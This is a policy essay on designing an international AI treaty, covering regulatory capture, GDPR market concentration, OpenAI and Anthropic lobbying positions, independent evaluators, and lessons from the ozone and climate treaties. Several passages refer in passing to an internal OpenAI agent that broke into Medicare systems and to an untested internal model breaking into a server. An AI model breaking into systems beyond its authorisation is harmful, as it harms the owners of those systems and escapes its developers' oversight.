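Companies will try to influence an AI treaty whether it binds every organisation that uses AI or only a few developers. Critics of each design warn that the largest developers would end up with rules that suit them. Both groups call this regulatory capture, but they don't always mean the same thing by the term.

### Capture, rivals' costs and lobbying

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a government can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping competitors out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had by then approved no new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

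Wei, Ezell and colleagues write in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that most people who warn of capture in AI policy have Stigler's version in mind. They define capture more broadly, as industry influence that causes a policy outcome harmful to the public interest. Under this definition, a company's successful lobbying for rules that are too weak also counts as capture.

Ordinary lobbying isn't capture in this sense. If OpenAI persuades negotiators to adopt a common form for incident reports, and the form helps regulators, the public has gained from the lobbying. If negotiators write a useless definition without any help from industry, that is a mistake rather than capture. Some definitions are looser. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as special interests affecting state intervention "in any of its forms", which would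 cover almost all successful lobbying.

In 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a different strategy, which they called raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from an increase in its own costs if its rivals' costs rise more. Suppose a rule adds 10 cents to a large developer's cost of producing a million words of output and $1 to its small competitors' cost. If the market price rises by 50 cents, the large developer earns 40 cents more on every million words it still sells.

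Companies can use this strategy without a regulator. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company alleged that the miners' union and the largest, most mechanised mines had agreed on wages that small mines couldn't afford. Even when there is a regulator, a large company's gain from a rule doesn't prove that the company influenced it.

### The charge against uniform rules

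The objection to uniform rules is that compliance costs that are trivial for OpenAI could ruin a small firm. Some of the best evidence on whether a uniform law favours large firms comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies, with minor exceptions, to organisations of every size.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or play videos. They took the 2,000 most visited sites in each of the 28 EU countries, the United States, Canada and the world as a whole, about 28,000 different sites in total. They used a program to open each homepage as if from France and record which vendors the browser contacted. They ran it just before the GDPR took effect and 13 more times by early December.

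Within a week, the average number of vendors per site fell by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of that increase came from Google and Facebook gaining relative to the rest. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version that *Management Science* published in 2023, reports the same two percentages.

By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared across vendors as a whole. In advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most closely, sites still used 6% fewer vendors and the market was 6.3% more concentrated. The later figures are hard to interpret. Vendor use had been growing for years, so the recovery may hide a lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues also had no proper control group, because the law changed how foreign sites treated European visitors. Regulators fined nobody in this industry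 until December 2020, and some sites may have returned to their old vendors once they saw little risk.

Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months in a separate study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, and also found that concentration increased after the law took effect.

American technology companies lobbied to weaken the GDPR before it passed, and Google still gained on its smaller competitors. This does not show that anyone captured the regulation. A uniform AI treaty could likewise help the largest developers even if they had no influence over its negotiators.

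### Would exempting small firms help?

An exemption would spare small firms the cost of compliance, but they could still lose customers. In the GDPR study, websites dropped vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may prefer large vendors because their products are better or because they comply more reliably, which reduces the site's legal risk. Exempting small vendors might have made them less attractive, since websites would have known even less about what they did with visitors' data.

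Suppose a hospital can buy a model from OpenAI, which has filed a safety report, or from a small developer that doesn't have to file one. If the hospital is liable for mistakes, its lawyers will probably feel safer with OpenAI. A treaty could reduce this advantage by letting exempt developers file a short report voluntarily and receive the same acknowledgement from the regulator.

A growing company also has to cross the threshold at some point. Khan (2026) compares the audits and tests above such a threshold to a tollbooth for startups in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a proposal by OpenAI. The burden may not matter much to a company that can afford a frontier model. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the worry about regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs.

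Companies can lobby for exemptions as well as duties. Two experts in the same study independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

Industries threatened by AI, as well as AI developers, might capture a uniform treaty. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, media companies, schools, health care and finance. If a treaty put binding duties on all deployers, an association of lawyers could press for rules that made automated legal advice too expensive to offer, and present them as consumer protection. Stigler thought occupational licensing often worked like this. Such groups would gain much less from shaping a voluntary code, which is an advantage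 of leaving deployers in the lower tier.

### The charge against tiered rules

A tiered treaty might bind only five to ten companies. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose. A frontier developer can employ several people full-time to argue about how to count training compute, while hardly anyone else has a reason to follow the argument.

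Officials also need these companies' help. *Law Proofing the Future* observes that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. This can distort a rule even if nobody takes a bribe. For example, an OpenAI engineer may sincerely believe that the best test of a model's hacking skills is the one OpenAI already uses.

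A captured disclosure body would probably ask for too little information, rather than keep out competitors as Stigler described. Companies in the upper tier gain little from heavy duties that their small competitors don't share, so they have more reason to seek light ones. Disclosure rules also give a regulator no power to refuse entry, unlike the licences that Trager and colleagues or Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, which a captured regulator could use to keep a rival out of the market.

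The interviews by Wei and colleagues support this expectation. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most of the experts were American, and four of the interviews were with experts in Europe. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on firms using AI policy against competitors.

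| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda | 15 | A company's own safety policy becomes the starting point for a law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding for laboratories, and access to computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
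| Status | 7 | Officials defer to people who build the technology |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Two of the specific complaints concern tiers. One expert said that companies had tried to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act so that it would cover fewer models. Another described attempts to shift duties from the developers of general-purpose models to deployers. Developers may therefore lobby against tiering itself if the alternative is a treaty that makes their customers responsible.

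These are informed opinions from early 2024, before any general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States or the EU. Wei and colleagues didn't choose the experts at random, showed them a list of possible channels, and contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Most of the experts didn't think American AI policy had been captured.

Later researchers have looked for evidence of corporate influence in documents. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 cases in 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation, and companies breaking or stretching existing laws. These counts show which tactics journalists noticed, but not whether the tactics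 changed any laws.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the suspicion that companies overwhelm American agencies with technical evidence. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. For comments of equal length, those from universities, civil-society groups, governments and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture.

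A company that can get a private meeting has less need to write a well-documented comment. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited laws and government documents two to three times as often as the companies did, so businesses may leave the formal argument to them. The result is reassuring about open consultations but is little evidence of what happens outside them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

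On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for an American federal law on frontier AI. Khan, who reproduces and annotates it for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, considers it among the first comprehensive frameworks that a frontier developer has offered policymakers. The proposed law would adopt the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, require yearly independent audits, and require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department.

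The proposal contains most of what critics of tiered rules fear. CAISI would develop its methods with the developers it evaluates, and Khan warns that a neutral law based on industry's benchmarks is in effect an industry regime. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block it, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Congress would also bar states from enforcing their own laws on the same risks. Khan points out that if Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, nothing effective would replace the state laws.

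States also use preemption. According to the California Legislature, SB 53 overrides local rules that cities or counties adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A developer could try to use a treaty the same way, by telling a national parliament that stricter rules would conflict with the international standard. Negotiators can prevent this with one sentence stating that the treaty's duties are a minimum.

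Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic, which had differed with OpenAI before, published a framework that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
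| California SB 53 (2025) | Gave it qualified praise once it was law | Supported it before the governor signed |
| Federal framework (June 2026) | Compulsory tests, with no power to block a release | Tests, with power to block or reverse a release |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Announced support hours before the governor signed | Endorsed both bills earlier |

Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) describes Anthropic as the only major AI company that publicly supported SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson called the law a path to "harmonization with the federal government" if California implemented it correctly, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

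Governor Newsom signed the two newer bills on 9 September 2026, and Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* presents the companies' approval as a reason for suspicion. SB 813 sets up independent organisations that can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. But Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813's framework voluntary, so the developers gave up very little by supporting it. The idea doesn't seem to have come from them, since Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit group, as the bill's source.

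On the same day, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

### Self-interest or sincerity?

A cynic would explain all of this as self-interest. OpenAI already publishes a safety framework and employs people to test its models, so a law that requires both would cost it little. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. A single federal law would also remove the risk that some state passes a much stricter one. The blueprint defines safety as preventing catastrophes, which leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, and Khan notes that this moves much of the burden from developers to the government.

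OpenAI's change of position can also look opportunistic. In 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political committee, Leading the Future, that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. By June 2026 the company was recommending the Act's final version, which had moved closer to California's law, as a model for Congress.

The more generous explanation is competition. A developer that delays a model for two months of extra tests loses customers to one that doesn't, and only a binding rule can make both wait. A company that wanted to be careful would therefore ask for mandatory rules, as OpenAI did. Its blueprint also rejects blanket protection from liability and puts the heaviest duties on the largest developers, not startups. By September OpenAI also knew much more about what its own agents could do.

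OpenAI called for mandatory rules on 9 September, the same day, California time, that it belatedly told Australia about the Medicare breach. It may have concluded that voluntary reporting was inadequate, or it may have wanted to look responsible before the news came out.

Support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity when the rule would burden the company. The blueprint would require reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models", which might well exclude the internal agent that broke into Medicare. It would be evidence of sincerity if OpenAI now supports compulsory reports to foreign governments about internal agents, and evidence against it if OpenAI's lobbyists worked to keep the narrower wording.

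Preemption offers a similar test. A company that mainly wants good national rules could accept state laws staying in force until CAISI can carry out its evaluations, while one that mainly wants to be rid of state laws would insist on immediate preemption. Outsiders could also compare companies' public statements with their private lobbying, though this usually depends on leaks. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

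Anthropic's position is riskier for the company, because a government with the power to block releases could use that power against it, as the June export order showed. But Anthropic might also expect its models to pass more easily than its competitors' models. Treaty negotiators can accept a developer's proposal for a reporting duty and reject its proposal for who writes the tests without deciding which explanation is right.

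### Safeguards

Seats for public representatives are the most visible safeguard and probably the weakest by themselves. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a standards commission with a seat for a business in the AI industry. McNerney's office now describes working groups that collect views from interested parties. In either kind of body, a consumer advocate with little time to prepare will struggle against a developer's technical staff. A public-interest seat needs its own research budget, and its holder needs access to the same confidential test results.

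The evidence for funding evaluators independently is stronger. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

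A treaty could copy this by having frontier developers pay into a fund and the regulator assign the evaluator. Checking an evaluator's work would be harder than repeating a smoke measurement, because experts still disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities. CIO Dive reports that California's registry will have standards for auditors' independence, but a company that can choose among registered auditors can still look for a lenient one. Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since the United States has only about five frontier developers.

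The regulator would have to hire people from frontier developers, since few others have the skills. Limits on moving between regulator and company are therefore important but awkward. In 2018 Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. OpenAI's blueprint proposes fast hiring and temporary tours of duty in government, but Khan finds no rules in it on conflicts of interest or on waiting periods before a return to industry. A five-year ban on returning would drive away most good applicants. It seems more practical to bar evaluators from working on a former employer's models, and from lobbying their old office for a year or two after they leave.

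Publishing submissions takes little effort and makes other checks possible. Tran and colleagues could count citations only because American agencies post most comments online. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, and those figures exist only because officials had to register the meetings. A treaty body could publish every proposal it receives on thresholds and tests, along with a list of meetings, and withhold only details that would help an attacker. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough, and one thought disclosing meetings would help only slightly.

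Scheduled reviews of the threshold give outsiders time to prepare evidence. California's yearly recommendations for updating SB 53 must take international standards into account, according to the Governor of California (2025). But each review also gives developers a new chance to ask for a higher threshold. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. She recommends public consultation and published reasons for each change.

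A treaty could also make the threshold harder to raise than to lower, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote and a published study of the models that would leave the upper tier. That would protect against lobbying by the largest developers, but if the threshold only ever fell, it would eventually reach the small firms that the tiers were meant to spare. Any reduction that would bring in companies below a set size should therefore require the same vote and study.

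## Which design states would join and keep to

Even a treaty with a sensible threshold and independent evaluators can fail if the governments that matter don't join, or join and then leave. Negotiators can usually attract more members by asking less of them. A tiered treaty is partly meant to avoid this trade-off between membership and strictness, because it requires a lot of the few states with frontier developers and little of the others.

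### Why perfect compliance can be a bad sign

Governments keep most of the treaties they join. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took this as evidence that treaties rarely need punishments. They thought most violations happen because the treaty's text is unclear or because the state lacks the staff and money to comply.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance rates can be misleading because governments choose what to sign. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a treaty requires almost nothing new, nearly every member complies, and the high compliance rate shows only that the duties were shallow. A deeper treaty gives members more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger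 enforcement.

If all ten companies that signed the Paris Call comply in 2027, that will be weak evidence that it worked. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the text lacks teeth. OpenAI already publishes information about its models' limits, so it could keep much of its promise without changing anything.

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties can survive when no world government enforces them. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. In his models of pollution treaties, such agreements attracted many members only when cooperation added little to what countries would have done anyway. When there was a lot to gain from cooperation, most countries stayed out and enjoyed the cleaner air that others paid for.

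Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that the trade-off between membership and depth depends on the assumption that all members adopt the same policy. If a treaty can set different duties for different members, a reluctant state can join without weakening anyone else's. Uruguay, for example, could join on lighter terms without reducing what the United States must disclose. This is probably the best theoretical argument for tiers, but tiers don't remove the temptation to free-ride that Barrett describes. They also don't help if a state with frontier developers refuses its own duties.

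### Ten imaginary states

An example with invented numbers shows the attraction and the weakness of tiers. Ten states are negotiating a disclosure treaty, and only two of them, A and B, have frontier developers. Only members receive the developers' reports, which would be worth 4 to each member, 2 from A's companies and 2 from B's. Full disclosure duties would place a burden of 3 on A and 3 on B, leaving each with a net gain of 1.

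Under a uniform treaty, the other eight states would each have to make their small firms pay for tests and build a regulator that can evaluate frontier models. This would cost them 6 each, so they would stay out. Under a tiered treaty, each would only have to staff a contact point and promote a voluntary code, which would cost 1. They would gain 3 each, so they would join.

Negotiators could also keep the duties uniform and weaken them until every state can accept them. Suppose the treaty requires only a one-page yearly statement, which costs each state 1 and is worth 1.5. All ten states would join and comply, but gain far less than under the tiered treaty.

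| Situation | Each of the eight | State A | State B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full uniform duty | 0 (outside) | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Weak uniform duty | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 5 |
| Tiered duty | +3 | +1 | +1 | 26 |
| Tiered duty, B refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 (outside) | 7 |
| The same, and a quarter of A's frontier work moves to B | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0 (outside) | 2.5 |
| A leaves too | −1 | 0 (outside) | 0 (outside) | −8 |

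Suppose B's government decides that disclosure would help A's companies overtake its own. It estimates its loss from disclosure at 6 instead of 3 and refuses to join. The remaining members receive only the reports from A's companies, which are worth 2 to each member. The eight still gain a little, but A now loses 3 by disclosing and gains only 2 in return.

Leakage makes this worse. One of A's developers might train its next model in B, which requires no reports. If a quarter of A's frontier work moves, the remaining reports are worth only 1.5 to each member. Nine of the ten states remain in the treaty, but their total gain falls from 26 to 2.5. The table also leaves out the investment that A loses and B attracts. A has good reason to leave, and if it does, the other eight members will be paying for a treaty that produces no reports.

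The result depends on the numbers. If the duties cost A only 1, it would stay even after the leakage, so lighter duties would make the treaty more stable but also shallower. Tiers remove the trade-off between depth and membership for the eight, but it remains between A and B. The eight could also pay A to stay. If each gave it 0.25, A would be better off inside the treaty, even after the leakage. Kenya is unlikely to pay the United States, but it could offer something else, such as easier access to its market for companies that disclose.

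Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) warns that developers move towards the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. How many would actually move would depend heavily on what the treaty demands. A company that spends billions on data centres has little reason to move them to avoid a few million dollars of paperwork, but a ban on large training runs would give it a much stronger reason. Drafters can limit such moves by requiring each state to regulate its companies' foreign training runs as well as those on its territory, though a company could still move its headquarters.

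### Delayed duties in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known successful agreement that puts states in different tiers. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay their obligations by ten years. Richer countries had to stop producing and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), with small exceptions, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

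The delay wasn't enough to persuade China and India, which joined only in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had agreed in London to create a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs. Members also had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and Barrett gives these trade restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership. A country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers, and so did any company that moved there.

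Every UN member state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and Finke notes that no party has ever withdrawn. Countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by around 2066.

The lower tier caused some leakage. Developing countries could still legally make CFCs after 1996, and smugglers sold them in the United States and Europe. Customs officials in Miami reportedly ranked them second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists could detect the cheating because CFCs stay in the atmosphere, but a secret AI training run would leave no such evidence.

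The ozone treaty also addressed an easier problem. The American government estimated that the benefit of avoided skin cancers alone would far exceed the cost of giving up CFCs, so the most important state wanted the treaty out of self-interest. A similar calculation for AI would be much more disputed.

### From Kyoto to Paris

Climate negotiators also sorted states into two groups, with a worse result. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for industrialised countries. Five months before negotiators finished the text, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton never submitted the treaty to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

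China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006, but the treaty still gave it no target because the list of states with targets had been fixed in the 1990s. A compute threshold, by contrast, covers developers in any country once they pass it.

Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol throughout its first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their targets, though nine had to use credits from abroad. Several eastern European countries complied easily because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. Global carbon dioxide emissions still rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012. This record fits quite well with the warning from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little change from them.

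Some of the emissions that countries appeared to cut under Kyoto had also moved abroad, which is known as leakage. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2015) compared trade between countries with and without targets, and estimated that Kyoto commitments increased the carbon in a country's imports from countries without commitments by about 8%.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the two lists. Every party must submit a national plan, but each chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. This attracted nearly every country, including China, India and, for a time, the United States. Finke counts 194 parties but reports that only 57 had submitted their latest plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

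The UN Environment Programme projected in 2025 that warming this century would be limited to 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully implement their plans under the Paris Agreement, and would reach about 2.8°C under current policies. When governments adopted the agreement, projections were 3–3.5°C. Cheaper solar panels and batteries probably explain much of that improvement, so nobody can say how much is due to the agreement.

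The Paris Agreement shows the risk of letting each state decide what it will do, an approach Gilligan's argument is sometimes read as supporting. A government that chooses its duties alone has little reason to choose demanding ones. Duties that differ between states can still be demanding if states negotiate them and make their own promises depend on what others promise. If an AI treaty let the United States set its own compute threshold, the country could join without any American companies falling in the upper tier.

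### Who joined what in 2026

By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had backed the September call for control of frontier AI, but neither the United States nor China was among its original signatories. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that the original signatories are all, arguably, middle powers. According to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek article drawing on Wall Street Journal interviews, the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI rather than host the leading companies.

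States such as Norway and Kenya resemble the eight in the example. A disclosure treaty would require little of them and could bring them warnings that they don't get now. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, making a similar point about why his country signed. He said that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. But the call imposes no duties, so a signature doesn't show what a government would accept in a treaty.

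Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN that rapid progress was no reason to restrict AI through new structures of global governance, according to Reporter.gr. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, an Albanian report, adds that Washington and Beijing have both dismissed calls to slow development for safety. A disclosure treaty wouldn't require them to slow down, so they haven't quite refused the design examined here.

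China has meanwhile created its own organisation. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the signatories, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, met in Shanghai on 16 July. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil and Ethiopia. The organisation aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

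The founding terms reported so far don't mention any duty of disclosure for developers such as DeepSeek. The organisation therefore looks broad in membership but light on obligations, with training as a reason to join. Kazakhstan's president supported both the organisation and the September call, which is easy for a government to do when neither text requires much.

Even if the American and Chinese governments wanted a treaty, they might struggle to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the officials who can test frontier models are not the ones with much power over them. In the United States, CAISI has most of the testing expertise, but its agreements with developers are voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also relies on voluntary cooperation, asking developers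 for up to 30 days of access before they release certain models.

Talks between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 failed partly because the diplomats leading them had no technical staff or authority over frontier models, and the channel didn't survive the change of American president. Their failure supports Chayes and Chayes's argument that a government can fail to keep a promise simply because no agency is able to keep it. Asia Society expects the new dialogue to produce technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, probably on cybersecurity and biological weapons first, instead of a single treaty.

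Negotiators could also narrow what a treaty covers. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) argues that agreements on particular problems, such as autonomous weapons, are easier to reach because they leave governments less to bargain over. A treaty only on reporting break-ins by AI agents would fit that approach. It would be shallow in that it would not cover testing or internal use, but OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach shows that it could still change what companies do.

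### Making market access conditional

If the United States and China stay out of an agreement, other governments can still set conditions for companies that want to sell in their markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers do this together. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their plan, which names India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members as possible partners. These countries would let a company sell in their combined markets only if it accepted independent audits and testing before deployment. They would also share laboratories and a system for monitoring incidents, and agree on a common position before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

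Without the plan, state B would lose a net 2 by joining and nothing by staying out. If its economy would lose 3 from being excluded from the members' markets, B would do better to join. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in much the same way, as does the EU's carbon border charge. Since January 2026, the EU has applied the charge to imports such as steel and cement to keep their production from moving to countries without a carbon price.

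But the threat works only if B believes the eight would carry it out. Before any leakage, each of the eight gains 1 from the treaty when B stays out. If losing B's models lowers each one's payoff by 1.5, carrying out the threat would leave them worse off than having no treaty, and B's government can work that out. Firms that rely on those models, such as the Dutch firm that drafts discharge letters with an OpenAI model, would also soon object.

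A single country has sometimes succeeded in getting an AI developer to change its product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, then restored it four weeks later with an age check and clearer ways to object to the use of personal data. But those changes were easy to make. In 2024 Meta withheld a model from the EU instead of changing it, because it considered European rules too unpredictable.

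Völkerrechtsblog points out that the EU's data protection law influenced rules around the world because companies had to comply with it to enter the EU market, and that the AI Act has not yet had the effect its supporters hoped for. The coalition would have a larger market than the EU alone, and its members' economies together produce roughly as much as the American one, so any developer would be reluctant to lose access to them.

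BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that a policy adviser at an Ottawa event favored building a coalition because the adviser thought nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. Others expect less from a coalition. Brookings thinks collective efforts by middle powers should stay modest and aim to preserve choice and bargaining power. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, wants safety advocates in these countries to shift their focus from global governance to national interests.

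Membership is also a problem. India, Japan and South Korea didn't sign the September call at its launch, and Brazil joined the Chinese organisation. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection, so they would risk more than their AI markets suggest.

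LaForge and Orr's plan also has two gaps. A sales ban does little about models that anyone can download, including many Chinese ones. It also gives the coalition no control over models that a company uses only internally, unless the coalition judges the company's whole conduct instead of the product it wants to sell. Otherwise, OpenAI could sell a well-tested model in Brazil while an untested internal model broke into a Brazilian server.

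### Two complaints about fairness

States with frontier developers can object that they alone would bear the burden. American companies would have to reveal incidents and give evaluators access, while other countries would receive the warnings. The US Senate raised a similar objection to the Kyoto Protocol, and a president could probably win votes by raising it again.

The cost itself is a weak basis for the complaint. Even at $5 million a year each, ten developers together would pay less than the price of one large training run, and their countries receive most of the profits and tax revenue. The complaint is stronger when it concerns rivals, because if the threshold covers American models but not Chinese ones, only American companies have to share what they know about their failures. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, so a fixed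 threshold would probably bind leading Chinese developers soon after the American ones, but only if China joins.

States without frontier developers complain that they share the danger but have no influence over it. At the launch of the Shanghai organisation, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Völkerrechtsblog suggests the organisation could provide one through equal votes for all states in its main assembly, a technology-transfer fund paid for by the richer members, and a shared pool of computing power. These are a commentator's suggestions, not the terms that governments signed.

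Equal votes would address one complaint but worsen the other. A majority of states without frontier developers could lower the threshold or add duties that none of their own companies would have to follow, and the United States would refuse to join on those terms. The ozone treaty handled this by requiring majorities of both developed and developing countries for stricter controls, and by giving each group seven seats on the committee that runs its fund. An AI treaty could require majorities of both the states with frontier developers and the states without them for any change to the threshold. That would prevent countries such as Kenya from imposing a duty on OpenAI by themselves, and the United States and China from quietly raising the threshold together.

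A vote is also little use to a government that can't understand a test report. States without evaluators might reasonably value a shared laboratory or a few trained staff more than a seat on a council. Providing these would cost the countries with frontier developers little, and it would give states in the lower tier a reason to stay.

### Leaving and staying

Governments join a treaty more readily if they know they can leave, but easy withdrawal gives the other members less security. Finke examined how arms control and environmental treaties resolved this. None of them sets out conditions under which its purpose would be achieved and the whole treaty would end. They mostly provide for withdrawal by a single dissatisfied state.

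| Treaty | Terms for leaving | Who has left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | After extraordinary events that threaten supreme interests | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | The same kind of events, with three months' notice | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | After four years, with a year's notice | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | After three years, with a year's notice | United States, twice |
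| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Extraordinary events and 12 months' notice; withdrawal can't take effect during a war the state is fighting in | Nobody |

Montreal and Paris have almost identical exit terms, yet only Paris has lost a member, so the wording of the exit clause can't explain the difference. A country that left Montreal would face trade restrictions and save very little money, while one that leaves Paris faces mostly criticism. Kyoto also let members leave with a year's notice, and Canada did so in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. Its environment minister said that staying would cost about C$14 billion.

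Finke designs an exit from an agreement much stricter than a disclosure treaty, under which NATO members and China would limit the compute used for training. Finke assumes that nobody can switch off a defector's chips, so members would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter more while countries still gain from trading with each other. Finke recommends that the agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

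Governments did the reverse for ozone, agreeing in 1985 to do research and adding binding limits two years later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that, so the limits should come first and the conditions for lifting them afterwards. The paper acknowledges that, under a fixed term, developers that expect the limits to end could spend five years preparing for a much larger training run, and everyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby.

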